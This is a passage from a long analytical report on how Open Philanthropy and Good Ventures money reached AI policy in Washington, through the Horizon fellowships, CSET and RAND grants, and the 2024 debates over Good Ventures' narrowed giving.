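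The comparison is useful, but "mask" doesn't fit what the two organisations did. Open Philanthropy had put the first 15 names on its website, and Bordelon found several placements in the biographies on Horizon's. They were less open about money. Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on Horizon fellows since the first grant, saying the number was "in flux", and Zwetsloot did not answer when Bordelon asked how much of Horizon's funding still came from Open Philanthropy. A Senate office could easily have learned who had first paid for its fellow, but not how much Horizon still depended on that donor.

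### Present harms and licences

The critics who objected to the policy itself were academics, and they wanted more regulation of AI companies. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, feared that talk of human extinction would distract lawmakers from harms AI systems already cause, such as spreading misinformation, reproducing bias and weakening privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the focus on catastrophe "speculative science fiction". He expected Congress to legislate on AI once and then lose interest, so time spent on distant risks would leave less for present ones.

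Levine replied that Open Philanthropy funded many AI policy groups that did not share its concerns about catastrophe. Zwetsloot made a similar point about the fellows, telling the *Chronicle* that their work included auditing AI tools for equity. These replies show that the money also reached people who worked on present harms. They don't answer Venkatasubramanian's point about Congress's limited attention, because that point depends more on the total volume of advice than on its variety. But Politico did not show that any bill on bias or privacy had stalled because of work on catastrophic risk, so this part of the charge remained a prediction.

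Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley had proposed that companies should need a government licence to work on advanced AI. Raji predicted that licensing would entrench the few companies able to cope with it, including OpenAI and Anthropic, with their ties to the funder. Levine countered that rules for the most powerful models would burden only companies with vast resources, while start-ups that built less dangerous systems would be exempt.

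They were talking about different competitors. A start-up that makes a small model for hospitals gains from Levine's exemption, because it avoids a cost that its larger rivals bear. A start-up that wants to build a more powerful model than OpenAI's loses, because it must meet the licensing requirements before it has OpenAI's revenue. How much licences protect the leading companies therefore depends on where the law sets the threshold, not on who paid for the research behind the proposal. The companies also didn't all want licences. Altman had urged Congress to adopt them, but the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had written that June that he opposed them because they looked "like picking winners".

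### Did the fellowship select for belief?

Raji said the people in Open Philanthropy's network were "so homogenous in their ideology". Zwetsloot and Levine denied that the fellowship screened applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. Levine added that Open Philanthropy had played no "active role" in screening, training or placing fellows, even before Horizon became independent.

Bordelon checked the denial against a Google document that Open Philanthropy had last updated in August 2022. According to the document, the programme was open to people who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks and the long-term effects of technology, but it valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect candidates "to share any particular worldview or affiliation". By October 2023 this language was no longer on Horizon's page about the fellowship. On its own the document is ambiguous, since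 a person can be interested in catastrophic risks without believing that AI is likely to cause one.

Better evidence had been public for two years on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, but Politico didn't mention it in its article. According to the 2021 call for applicants, besides seniority, selection would largely depend on three things, the first being "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's longtermist interests and priorities". (Longtermism is the view that improving the distant future is a moral priority.) The application form included a question about how candidates' interests and plans matched Open Philanthropy's goals. When asked in the question session how the programme differed from TechCongress, the organisers said they were "particularly excited" about fellows who shared the funder's focus on the long-term implications of a few technologies.

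In its call for the next cohort, Open Philanthropy (2022) dropped the word "longtermist" but still asked for "sufficient alignment" with its priorities in AI, biosecurity and other global risks. The fellows in office when Bordelon wrote had applied under one of these two calls. Horizon was by then choosing its first cohort as an independent organisation, so Zwetsloot's denial may have been correct about its current practice, but it was misleading about how the fellows in Politico's article got their places.

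Levine's statement about Open Philanthropy's role was narrower and may be accurate. Zwetsloot told the *Chronicle* that he had run the project independently, with a "hands-off" funder that lent him its legal status until he could set up a nonprofit. But his team selected people under published criteria that named the funder's priorities. Open Philanthropy also said that a placement could be extended only if it, the fellow and the host all agreed.

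Despite these criteria, the first cohort was more varied than Raji's remark suggests. Open Philanthropy's published biographies show that three of the 15 fellows had worked at institutes devoted to existential or long-term risk, two of them at Cambridge and Oxford. Another had studied algorithmic fairness and went to the Center for Democracy and Technology to work on equity in government technology. A fifth had organised for Data for Black Lives and worked on a Census Bureau project about bias and AI. Data for Black Lives was one of the civil society groups whose September 2023 briefing on Capitol Hill Politico presented as a counterweight to Open Philanthropy's network. The biographies list jobs, not opinions, but someone who wanted only fellows who believed in an AI apocalypse would probably not have chosen this group.

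### How other outlets retold the story

Four days after the article appeared, Lazzaro (2023) summarised it in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, a newsletter for the business magazine Fortune. She wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence", though Bordelon had not used the word "covertly". She treated the fellowships as part of the technology industry's lobbying, and set them beside the nearly $69 million that five large companies had spent on lobbying the federal government in 2022. Her account merged the philanthropy and the industry into a single actor, although the academics' main complaint was that the philanthropy cared about a different set of problems.

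Conservative outlets soon made the story partisan. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a news service tied to the conservative Daily Caller website, opened its report with "a left-wing billionaire-backed philanthropic organization". It added that Moskovitz and Tuna had given overwhelmingly to Democrats, and cited InfluenceWatch on their support for left-wing causes. It kept Levine's denial about screening but left out the academics' names and arguments, apart from a line about researchers who thought the focus on existential risk was a distraction. It noted that two of the three Schumer lieutenants with Horizon fellows were Republicans, but didn't explain why a left-wing plan would place staff with them.

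The New American, a magazine further to the right, quoted Raji and Stretton at length. It wrote that Open Philanthropy appeared to be using a "tactic from the authoritarian playbook", cultivating fear so that people would accept more government control. It also misprinted the funder's $5.2 million grant to the Center for AI Safety as $5.2 billion.

Raji wanted Congress to regulate AI companies sooner and on more subjects. The New American used her words to argue that the demand for regulation was itself the threat. Politico's reporting could support both arguments because it was about funding, not the merits of a policy. Anyone who opposed an AI rule, whether they wanted more regulation or less, could now present its supporters as one donor's network.

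### The Washington Examiner and export controls

In November 2025 the Washington Examiner, a conservative newspaper, published another article about Horizon, *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. This time the focus was export controls, the rules that limit sales of advanced chips to China. Many effective altruists support these rules, and the newspaper noted that many national security hawks do too.

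The Examiner found two fellows' profiles on Horizon's website that mentioned export controls. One fellow had worked at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, "supporting export controls". The other had researched them at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that administers them. Both later received offers to stay in government. The newspaper also reported that in August 2025 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. While the fellow was there, Banks's office had also worked with the office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, on letters about Nvidia's dealings with China.

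This is better evidence of work on a specific policy than Politico had, but it doesn't show that the funder caused the policy. The phrase "supporting export controls" could describe advocacy or ordinary staff work on the subject. Banks's office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether its fellow had helped shape the bill. Showing influence would require knowing whether Banks had favoured such measures before the fellow arrived, which the article doesn't cover.

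Horizon told the Washington Examiner that it does not "take or advance particular policy positions" and that host organisations alone decide what fellows do. It said its fellows and its "many donors" span the ideological spectrum. The newspaper's reporting gave this some support, since Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and the conservative Heritage Foundation had recruited from the programme. A source close to Horizon said that fellows disagreed about export controls and effective altruism, and some had published essays against heavy regulation of AI. The Examiner also reused Stretton's 2023 quotation about conflicts of interest, which was about a different policy debate.

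The newspaper made a sounder point about careers. Fellows often stay in government, so a fellowship's effect outlasts the grant. Open Philanthropy had told applicants in 2021 that a large portion of the value came from moving people into careers that included government work. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile for prospective donors, reports that every fellow who had completed the programme had stayed in policy or public service. Critics are right that the programme aims at lasting influence. But once Congress or an agency pays a former fellow's salary, the donor can no longer reward or punish that person, and can only hope that the people it helped to select still think as they did when they applied.

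The recruitment criteria have since broadened. Applicants for the cohort that starts work by August 2027 need a "demonstrated interest in emerging technology" but no prior policy experience, according to a notice on a Rutgers University jobs site.

### Who funds Horizon now

Zwetsloot told the *Chronicle* in November 2023 that Horizon had to raise money from a wide range of sources to survive, and that it refused donors who seemed to want specific policy outcomes. The *Chronicle* named two other supporters, the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation. The *Examiner* counted $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy as seed funding, $11.8 million from Good Ventures in 2023, and millions more through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The $2.9 million grant was for the first cohort, when Horizon did not yet pay fellows itself.

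Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile built from tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 2022 to 2024. Grouped by the kind of payer, the list looks like this:

| Payer | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures Foundation and Open Philanthropy Action Fund | $11.9 million | 40% |
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | $6.5 million | 21% |
| Other charities that house donor-advised funds | $11.2 million | 37% |
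| All others | $0.5 million | 2% |

The Silicon Valley foundation made its payment in 2022, when Open Philanthropy was giving Horizon its launch grants, and it holds one of the accounts the couple use. Most or all of the $6.5 million is therefore probably theirs, which would bring their share to about 61 per cent. Horizon's small donors barely affect this figure; the Maurice Amado Foundation, for instance, gave $25,000 over two years.

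The $11.8 million from Good Ventures equaled nearly three years of Horizon's spending at the 2023 rate. Cause IQ's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists the institute's expenses that year as $4.2 million. The grant exceeds Horizon's total reported revenue for 2023, $4.35 million, so Horizon probably recorded much of it in another year.

The filings list no grant from Good Ventures or the Silicon Valley foundation in 2024. About 97 per cent of that year's $11.5 million came through donor-advised funds at three other charities, whose filings don't reveal the original donors. Horizon may have replaced most of the couple's money with gifts from new donors, as its statement to the Examiner implies, or some of the couple's money may have arrived by another route. Horizon could settle this by publishing its largest donor's share of its budget, the figure Bordelon asked Zwetsloot for in 2023.

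## RAND, Georgetown's CSET and the charge of steering Biden's AI policy

Horizon placed specialists in government offices. Two larger grantees of Open Philanthropy, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the RAND Corporation, advised the government, and reporters based much of their case about the Biden administration on these two. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director in 2019, held senior technology posts in the White House between March 2021 and June 2022 and then became RAND's chief executive. Critics claim that, through the two institutions, the funder's money influenced President Biden's policies, especially the executive order on AI of 30 October 2023 and the limits on chip exports to China.

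### Two very different budgets

CSET could hardly have existed without Open Philanthropy, which gave $55 million for its launch and another $42 million in 2021. When CSET announced the second grant, it said its funding for 2019 to 2025 totaled more than $100 million. It also thanked the Hewlett Foundation, a university network and Georgetown itself, but they gave far less than Open Philanthropy's $97 million.

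CSET's director, Dewey Murdick, argued in the announcement that this kind of money let researchers pursue the most important topics without worrying about short-term deliverables. He had a point, since a think tank that relies on small project grants must satisfy a funder every few months, and CSET had secured most of its budget for years. Its spokesperson, Tessa Baker, told Politico in October 2023 that the center kept "complete and independent discretion" over its projects and recommendations.

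But in the same announcement, CSET described the grant as a vote of confidence "both for the work that it has done and its policy outcomes". It also listed places where its former staff now worked, including the National Security Council, the White House science office and Congress. The funder did not write the announcement, but CSET evidently believed that its effect on policy had helped it win the money. A centre that believes this and has one large donor has a reason to consider which outcomes the donor would like, even if the donor never mentions them.

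RAND has advised the American government since the 1940s and would have survived without Open Philanthropy. The funder gave it $5.5 million in April 2023 and $10 million for biosecurity that May, both for Matheny to spend at his discretion. RAND's *Consolidated Financial Statements* for the fiscal year ending September 2023 show total revenue of $501.7 million, of which the two gifts would make up about 3 per cent. RAND's investments had lost more than three times the value of the gifts on paper the year before. Federal agencies supplied 88 per cent of its US contract and grant revenue.

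The 3 per cent figure understates how much the gifts mattered inside RAND, because most of its other money was tied to questions set by clients. RAND says publicly that requests from clients and grantmakers largely determine its research topics. A chief executive with $15.5 million to allocate as he likes can start work that no agency has ordered. Such money had been scarce at RAND, which recorded only $14.8 million in contributions in fiscal 2022, compared with $74.6 million in fiscal 2023.

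How dependent RAND looks on the couple varies with what their grants are measured against. Grantable's *The Rand Corporation* lists $50.0 million in grants to RAND between 2020 and 2024, of which Good Ventures gave $39.3 million, all of it in 2023 and 2024. That is 79 per cent of the recorded grants but only about 4 per cent of RAND's revenue for those two years. The most useful figure would be the funder's share of RAND's spending on AI policy, but RAND's accounts do not report that spending separately.

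### What the gifts to RAND paid for

Politico reported that the April 2023 gift was for research on "potential risks from advanced AI", which is the name of the funder's grant category. According to Open Philanthropy, Matheny put the money into a training programme in technology policy and a research fund to inform policymakers about emerging technology and security. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records a larger gift in October 2023, the month of the executive order, and Open Philanthropy listed two more for 2024. A further $6 million, which Open Philanthropy says followed its July 2024 support, went to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center.

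| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Technology policy training; research fund |
| May 2023 | $10 million | Biosecurity |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | Training; research fund; RAND's graduate school; a new China research centre |
| 2024 | $5 million | Emerging technology initiatives |
| 2024 | $2.5 million | Fellowships and research |
| After July 2024 | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center |

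The six gifts total $39.5 million. Describing them all as money for research on existential risk is misleading, because much of the work they supported has little to do with human extinction. But the training programme and the research fund were both aimed at policymakers, and the critics are right that the funder wanted RAND to have influence in Washington.

### Alstott's licensing proposal

The clearest example of advice to Congress came from Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND who had worked with Matheny in the Biden White House. On 19 April 2023 he emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations set up by eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar. The plan aimed to "constrain the proliferation" of the most capable systems. Alstott wrote that he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staffers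 from both parties and that it was "not a RAND report". He asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet.

*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* made the email public and pointed out that Open Philanthropy's first gift to RAND dated from the same month. The coincidence is weaker evidence than it looks, because a plan that had reached 40 staffers by 19 April was probably under way before the gift. But Open Philanthropy's investigations usually take weeks or months, so RAND may well have known that money was coming. Neither date shows that the funder asked for the plan or had seen it.

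RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, confirmed the email and said that Alstott had wanted discretion because the document was not yet final. This is plausible, since people often circulate drafts privately, though a draft sent to about 40 congressional staffers can influence them as much as a finished document. The licensing idea soon became public. Matheny testified to the House Science Committee (2023) on 22 June, and Politico reported that he recommended licensing both there and in the Washington Post.

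The episode does more damage to RAND's claim that it does not advocate specific policies. Hiday could answer that Alstott's plan was not a RAND product, but a staffer who receives a licensing plan from a senior RAND scientist will probably associate it with RAND. RAND's chief executive then argued publicly for the same kind of measure. Both men were advocating a specific policy, regardless of who paid for their work.

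Congress did not adopt the advice. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley included licensing in their framework that September, but they had also heard the idea from others, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, and the framework never became law. After Alstott testified to a Senate subcommittee about existential risks the same month, Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, said that the testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". The remark is good evidence that Romney listened to Alstott, but it is not evidence that Open Philanthropy had told Alstott what to say.

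### RAND and the executive order

The best-supported claim of influence on the Biden administration is that RAND had a part in the executive order, because Matheny said so himself. According to the Washington Examiner, he told colleagues at an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed" new export limits and a major executive action that he expected the White House to take the following week. Biden signed the order on 30 October, so Matheny had some knowledge of its timing.

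His remark should be discounted somewhat, because the head of a research organisation has every reason to tell staff that their work matters, and "informed" can cover anything from a paper an official once read to a paragraph in the order itself. Later accounts used stronger words. VentureBeat, a technology news site, summarised a second Politico investigation, published in December 2023, as claiming that RAND researchers were key policy influencers behind the order's requirements. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington*, an opinion article, said that RAND had "heavily shaped" the order, and in the next sentence mentioned $25 million from Open Philanthropy.

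RAND could be expected to play some part. Federal agencies are its main customers, it runs research centres for them, and both Matheny and Alstott had recently worked in the White House offices that dealt with technology. The administration needed people who understood AI and biological weapons, and it asked people it already knew. Such contacts give RAND an advantage over organisations without them, but Matheny and Alstott had theirs before Open Philanthropy gave RAND its first large gift.

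The order also went well beyond the funder's concerns. The White House organised it around eight principles, one of which was safety and security, and told agencies to take account of industry, academia, civil society, labour unions and foreign allies. It required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government but did not require them to obtain licences, the most ambitious measure in Alstott's plan. RAND may have had a large effect on a few technical requirements and very little on the rest. Finding out would require comparing RAND's memos with successive drafts of the order.

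Whatever RAND achieved through Biden's executive order on AI did not last, because President Trump repealed the order within hours of returning to office in January 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

### The House committee's letter to NIST

The order led to a new AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). On 14 December 2023, six leaders of the House Science Committee, three from each party, wrote to NIST's director about the institute. Office of Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023) lists the signers, including the Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, and the senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren. According to Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023), they wanted to know how the institute would award research money and who would oversee it.

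RAND was an obvious candidate for such awards, given its federal work and its advice on the order. If NIST had chosen it without open competition, critics could have said that a donor had paid a think tank, which helped design an order that then brought it money. The letter is evidence that legislators from both parties saw a risk in how NIST might choose recipients, but it does not establish that RAND received an award or that Open Philanthropy influenced one.

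In February 2024 three of the signers, Lofgren, Haley Stevens and Jay Obernolte, joined a request for another $10 million for the institute (Office of Haley Stevens, *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership*, 2024). The signers were not trying to stop it. They evidently thought the government should pay for AI safety research and be able to explain who got the money. It is fair to ask any public agency for that explanation, and the case for asking is stronger in a small field where applicants, advisers and reviewers may have the same private donor.

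### Ben Buchanan's White House salary

In April 2026, the Washington Examiner published records it had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act in *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. The records concerned Ben Buchanan, who directed CSET's project on cybersecurity and AI until Matheny brought him into the White House. Matheny did so under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, the law behind the Horizon placements, and asked Buchanan to help write the administration's AI policies. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits.

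Georgetown handled Buchanan's payroll while he worked at the White House, but the federal government reimbursed the university at the end of each month, which counts against the newspaper's framing. Taxpayers therefore covered his pay, whereas a nonprofit paid Horizon's fellows. The records do not show Open Philanthropy's money supporting his work at the White House.

Matheny recruited Buchanan from CSET, the centre Matheny had founded, when Open Philanthropy was paying for nearly all of its work. An official who expects to return to an institute with one donor has some reason not to offend that donor. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had taken leave from a professorship at Georgetown, so his return may have depended more on the university than on CSET's budget. He said he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and had answered only to Biden and senior White House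 staff. He also noted that both Biden and Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

The Examiner linked Buchanan's work to Anthropic through the limits on chip exports. Semafor, a news site, had called him one of the key architects of those limits. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic in early 2021, around the time Matheny and Buchanan joined the administration, and in 2025 Anthropic sent a letter urging Trump's officials to keep the controls. This sequence is weak evidence that Moskovitz steered the policy, because Anthropic was a new company with no product on the market in 2021 and sent its letter about four years after Buchanan was hired. Anthropic probably gains when Chinese rivals cannot buy the best chips, but so do other American AI companies, and people with no link to Moskovitz supported the controls on military grounds.

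The newspaper conceded that Matheny's and Buchanan's ties to CSET did not mean that the think tank or its donors had dictated their opinions, since donors often choose people who already agree with them. But it kept the headline claim that a nonprofit had "shaped" policy.

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, had gone further in 2024. He wrote to several federal agencies that such appointments raised "reasonable concerns" that fellows were shaping policy for their organisations' funders, and he named Moskovitz. He also claimed that large AI companies were using the appointments to pursue an "anti-competitive agenda" from inside government. His worry about who pays officials is reasonable on ethics grounds, but it applies more to fellows whom a nonprofit supports entirely than to Buchanan, given the monthly reimbursements. His claim about the companies would need evidence that one of them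 had asked for a policy and that a fellow had delivered it.

Critics on the left cited the same connections in a different complaint. *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024), published in the socialist magazine Jacobin, said that the Biden administration had given effective altruist think tanks ready access, which they used to push a hawkish line and present AI as a new arms race. Jacobin objected to the policy Buchanan helped to achieve, whereas Cruz's complaint was about the people behind it and their supposed corporate sponsors. The two accounts agree on the funding and the think tanks' access but differ on whose interests the policy served, which the funding records cannot settle.

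Many donors try to get people they trust into government. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist, told Politico that Open Philanthropy was following "the same playbook" as Eric Schmidt, the former Google executive, who had built his own network of funded experts in Washington. The comparison makes Open Philanthropy look less unusual but no less influential. When VentureBeat returned to the subject in early 2024, some of its interviewees were deeply concerned about a billionaire-funded ideology in the debate over AI security, and some accepted that longer-term risks belonged in that debate.

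### Discretionary gifts and the missing instructions

The claim that Open Philanthropy directed the advice still rests on inference from its funding. Reporters obtained Alstott's email, Matheny's remark to his own staff and Buchanan's personnel records. A donor's instructions might have appeared in such private material, but the published accounts of it contain none. This doesn't prove that the funder never asked for anything, because conversations leave no records and three disclosures are a small sample.

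The terms of the gifts to RAND also suggest that Open Philanthropy did not direct its work. Open Philanthropy let Matheny decide how to spend the money, whereas a donor who wants a particular report normally pays for that report. Hiday also said that RAND's rules prevent any funder from influencing its analysis or outcomes.

A critic could fairly reply that rules about research independence don't stop a funder from gaining influence by choosing whom to fund. In explaining the first gift, Open Philanthropy said it had been impressed with Matheny's work at CSET, in the White House and at IARPA, an intelligence research agency. It knew what he cared about, so it could let him spend the money freely and still expect to like the results.

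The overlap with Anthropic is more troubling, and the gift made in October 2023, the month the government issued rules for companies like Anthropic, shows it most clearly. Luke Muehlhauser recommended the $10.5 million gift, partly for research on technology policy, while he sat on Anthropic's board. Matheny, who would decide how to spend the money, had joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in September. The trust has five members and a role in choosing the company's directors.

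As with Muehlhauser, the defence of Matheny was that he had no money at stake. Hiday called him a "financially disinterested trustee" and said his seat had been reviewed for conflicts of interest. That leaves open whether people who help govern an AI company should also fund and lead outside research on how to regulate it. Even a reader who trusts both men could reasonably wish someone else had made the grant.

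CSET's safeguards have a similar gap. Employees must disclose outside interests to their managers, who keep an internal register, review it twice a year and can remove someone from a project. Outsiders cannot inspect the register. These rules can address a conflict such as a researcher owning shares in a chipmaker, but not the whole centre's dependence on one donor.

### Who pays for CSET and RAND now

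CSET has more donors than it did in 2021. Its *Funding Policy* groups them by size of gift. The funder, still listed under its old name, Open Philanthropy, is the only one in the top category of $10 million or more. Six donors have given between $1 million and $10 million: the investor Craig Falls, Google.org, the Musk Foundation, the NobleReach Foundation, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and the Hewlett Foundation. Another 23 entries cover smaller gifts, some anonymous.

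If the list covers all gifts since 2019, its categories allow a rough estimate of Open Philanthropy's share of CSET's funding. The other 29 entries must add up to between $7.9 million and about $66 million. Open Philanthropy had committed $97 million by 2021, so its share is between about 60 and 92 per cent, and any later grants from it would raise both figures. The estimate is a poor guide to any single year. The large 2021 grant was due to run only until 2025, so CSET may depend on the funder much less than it did, or it may have renewed the arrangement on similar terms.

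The new donors help CSET against the charge that it belongs to one network, but they bring a different problem because some are companies with a direct financial interest in the AI policy CSET studies. Google.org, the charitable arm of a leading AI developer, is among the donors. Microsoft, Apple, Scale AI and Schmidt Sciences, which Eric Schmidt co-founded, have each given between $15,000 and $200,000. Nvidia, whose chip sales the export controls restrict, has given less than $15,000. These sums are too small to keep CSET running.

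RAND still gets most of its money from government. Its *Consolidated Financial Statements* for the year ending September 2025 show revenue of $555.7 million, with federal agencies supplying 92 per cent of the US contract and grant portion. A political shift in Washington could therefore hurt RAND far more than the loss of any philanthropist.

Gifts have nevertheless become more important to RAND. Contributions reached $96.7 million in fiscal 2025, or 17 per cent of revenue, compared with 4 per cent in fiscal 2022. A single donor, not named in the accounts, was behind about 68 per cent of the contributions promised but not yet paid. That is roughly $35 million, more than RAND recorded in contributions from all donors in fiscal 2024.

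## 2024: Good Ventures narrows its giving, and Republican outreach loses a funder

Unlike RAND, many smaller groups cannot withstand the loss of a single philanthropist, and in June 2024 some of them lost funding from Good Ventures. The foundation's cuts were small and mostly unrelated to party politics, but they added to a public argument about what Moskovitz would fund. In November, two weeks after Republicans won the White House and both houses of Congress, the man who ran Open Philanthropy's AI policy grants confirmed that Good Ventures did not want to fund some kinds of conservative advocacy on AI.

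### The June notice

Good Ventures announced that it would leave "a handful of sub-causes" worth less than 5 per cent of its annual grantmaking, and by default take up no new causes in the near term. It was not closing any whole programme, and the sub-causes made up less than a tenth of any one focus area. It had already told the affected grantees. If the foundation was giving about $600 million a year through Open Philanthropy, as one critic estimated that autumn, the cuts came to less than $30 million.

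The notice attributed the decision to limited attention. Good Ventures had added causes quickly to raise its giving to a "spend-down" rate, without allowing for the time its leaders would need to engage with each one. They now wanted to concentrate on strategies they felt "more bought in" to. The notice also said that the foundation, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made the decision, and that the foundation was very likely leaving good opportunities unfunded. It expressed hope that other donors would support some of them.

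It did not list the sub-causes or mention either political party. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, gave one example of work the foundation would not fund: research on "digital minds", which asks whether AI systems could deserve moral consideration. People in the affected fields said it would also not fund work on the welfare of wild animals, farmed shrimp and insects, or some work on gene editing. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, lost its main funder for work on invertebrates and wild animals. Another donor, the Navigation Fund, promised to support its insect research through 2026, but most of the other projects had no secure replacement funding.

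Berger called heavy reliance on one funder "a structural risk", especially in work on global catastrophes, which includes AI safety. He also warned that his staff would apply a higher bar to any grant likely to need much of Good Ventures' attention, and said the change had sped up plans to advise other donors. In 2018 Open Philanthropy had seen little need for other donors. In 2024 it still had the couple's money, but it could no longer count on them to support whatever its staff recommended.

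### Moskovitz on the costs of giving

Moskovitz answered questions about the notice at length on the effective altruism movement's main discussion site. He has since deleted his account, so his comments appear as anonymous, but many replies address him by name.

He said that energy, attention, stress and political influence were all "more finite than capital". Insect welfare, for instance, needed little money, but he was not convinced that it deserved priority over chickens, cows and pigs, and he preferred that someone with stronger feelings take charge of it. He also felt "anxiety about potential retribution from our national political work", which he described as a stressful sideline that year. He believed in that work and did not suggest dropping it, but his party donations drew on the same limited energy as his philanthropy, which he was cutting back.

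The main dispute became how much Moskovitz cared about reputation. Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the discussion site LessWrong, which could no longer expect support from Good Ventures under the new limits. He guessed that Moskovitz and his wife were avoiding work that could hurt their public standing or that looked "weird" in damaging ways. Moskovitz first called this "basically right", adding that the harm fell on the whole movement. He later withdrew the comment because readers had taken it to mean that he cared only about public relations. He said he could not separate himself from responsibility for what grantees did, "reputationally or otherwise", and that he no longer wanted to discover that he had paid to give a platform to someone he loathed.

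Moskovitz gave an example of how the single-network charge can affect a donor. In 2019 the couple funded a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's progressive district attorney. Moskovitz said that the grant was for unrelated work and that he had not even voted for Boudin. Many people in the city still reviled the couple for backing Boudin, and a public clarification barely helped.

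Another participant suggested that Moskovitz endow an independent body to make its own grants, so that its choices would no longer reflect on him. Moskovitz replied that he had once proposed the same thing, but his team had persuaded him that critics would blame him anyway. Holding a funder responsible for everything its grantees do has a perverse effect. A donor who expects such blame has good reason to fund only people whose statements he can defend, and the groups he supports will then look more like a single network.

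Moskovitz also disputed how much power he had. He said it came from the lack of other funders, not from any formal control over Open Philanthropy, and he offered to leave its board. He was largely right about the source of his power, but that didn't make it less real. A refusal that would do a group little harm in a field with five large donors can decide whether the group exists in a field with only one.

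Habryka blamed Open Philanthropy for some of that dependence. He said it had declined to fund Lightspeed Grants, his attempt to build a grantmaking service for donors other than Jaan Tallinn, and that its staff had discouraged him from working on such projects. Another participant thought it natural for Tallinn to pay for these projects instead. Moskovitz agreed that having Good Ventures as the sole funder got in the way of diversification, and accepted "a good deal of responsibility" for the time lost. He had expected more donors to follow when Bankman-Fried's money arrived, but no longer did after FTX collapsed.

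He was less clear about what grantees could expect in future. He said that every detail he gave led people in the movement to demand more, so he would choose to be "less legible". This may have spared him some arguments, but applicants now had to guess what Good Ventures would fund.

### Habryka's accusation and Muehlhauser's answer

Habryka raised the subject of conservative AI policy groups separately on LessWrong; Moskovitz's comments on the notice did not discuss them. Habryka wrote that, as far as he could tell from what he had heard, Open Philanthropy would not fund anything "even slightly right of center in any policy work". He thought this was because Moskovitz was active in the Democratic Party and did not want to be associated with the right. Habryka argued that any grantee that wanted to work with conservatives might fear losing all its funding, and that the money was therefore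 pushing AI policy towards polarisation.

Habryka was repeating hearsay, and he had a grievance. But he also talked regularly to people in and around Open Philanthropy, and he became more precise when someone raised the Horizon fellowship as a counterexample. He agreed that Open Philanthropy supported bipartisan programmes and said that many of its staff would love to fund more groups on the right. He predicted that Horizon's funding would be in danger if the public came to associate it with Republicans, for instance through a prominent former fellow, but not if the public came to associate it with Democrats. This claim of unequal treatment is more plausible than a ban on funding everything right of centre.

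Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the AI policy grants, responded to this and other criticism on 14 November 2024 in *lukeprog's Quick takes* (lukeprog, 2024). He wrote that reducing AI risk was neither a liberal nor a conservative goal and that almost all the American work his team funded was nonpartisan or bipartisan. But he said that most people in AI policy were personally left of centre and had more contacts on that side. He therefore considered work that engaged conservatives "especially urgent and neglected", and said that Open Philanthropy regularly recommended it to several funders.

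A reader named Jason noticed that Muehlhauser had not said whether Good Ventures was one of them. Jason had no objection to a donor declining work that conflicted with the donor's values, but he thought a funder this important to a field should be open about such a limit so that others could adjust. For example, someone who cared about conservative outreach might earn money and donate it instead of looking for a job that nobody would fund.

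Five days later Muehlhauser explained that Good Ventures had told Open Philanthropy "some time ago" that it did not think it was the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He described the boundary as fuzzy, liable to shift and "pretty far from" the total aversion Habryka had alleged. The foundation still funded plenty of work that engaged Republicans, including Horizon's fellows, and Open Philanthropy sent other proposals elsewhere. Another reader asked which kinds of advocacy he meant, but got no answer in that discussion.

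This admission is more credible than most of the exchange because Muehlhauser was defending his employer and the admission did not help it. The timing of the restriction is still uncertain, since "some time ago" could mean before or after the June notice, and the notice does not identify conservative AI policy as one of the sub-causes it covered. The restriction may have been an older understanding that people outside Open Philanthropy learned of only in November.

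### The evidence from named grants

Four recipients came up in the debate or in the funder's earlier history, and they help to show how far Habryka's accusation holds.

| Recipient | Work funded | Bearing on the accusation |
|---|---|---|
| Civita, a Norwegian think tank | Building support for foreign aid among conservative lawmakers | Right of centre, but outside American politics |
| American Conservative Union | Criminal justice reform, in 2021 | Clearly conservative, but not AI and before the 2024 restrictions |
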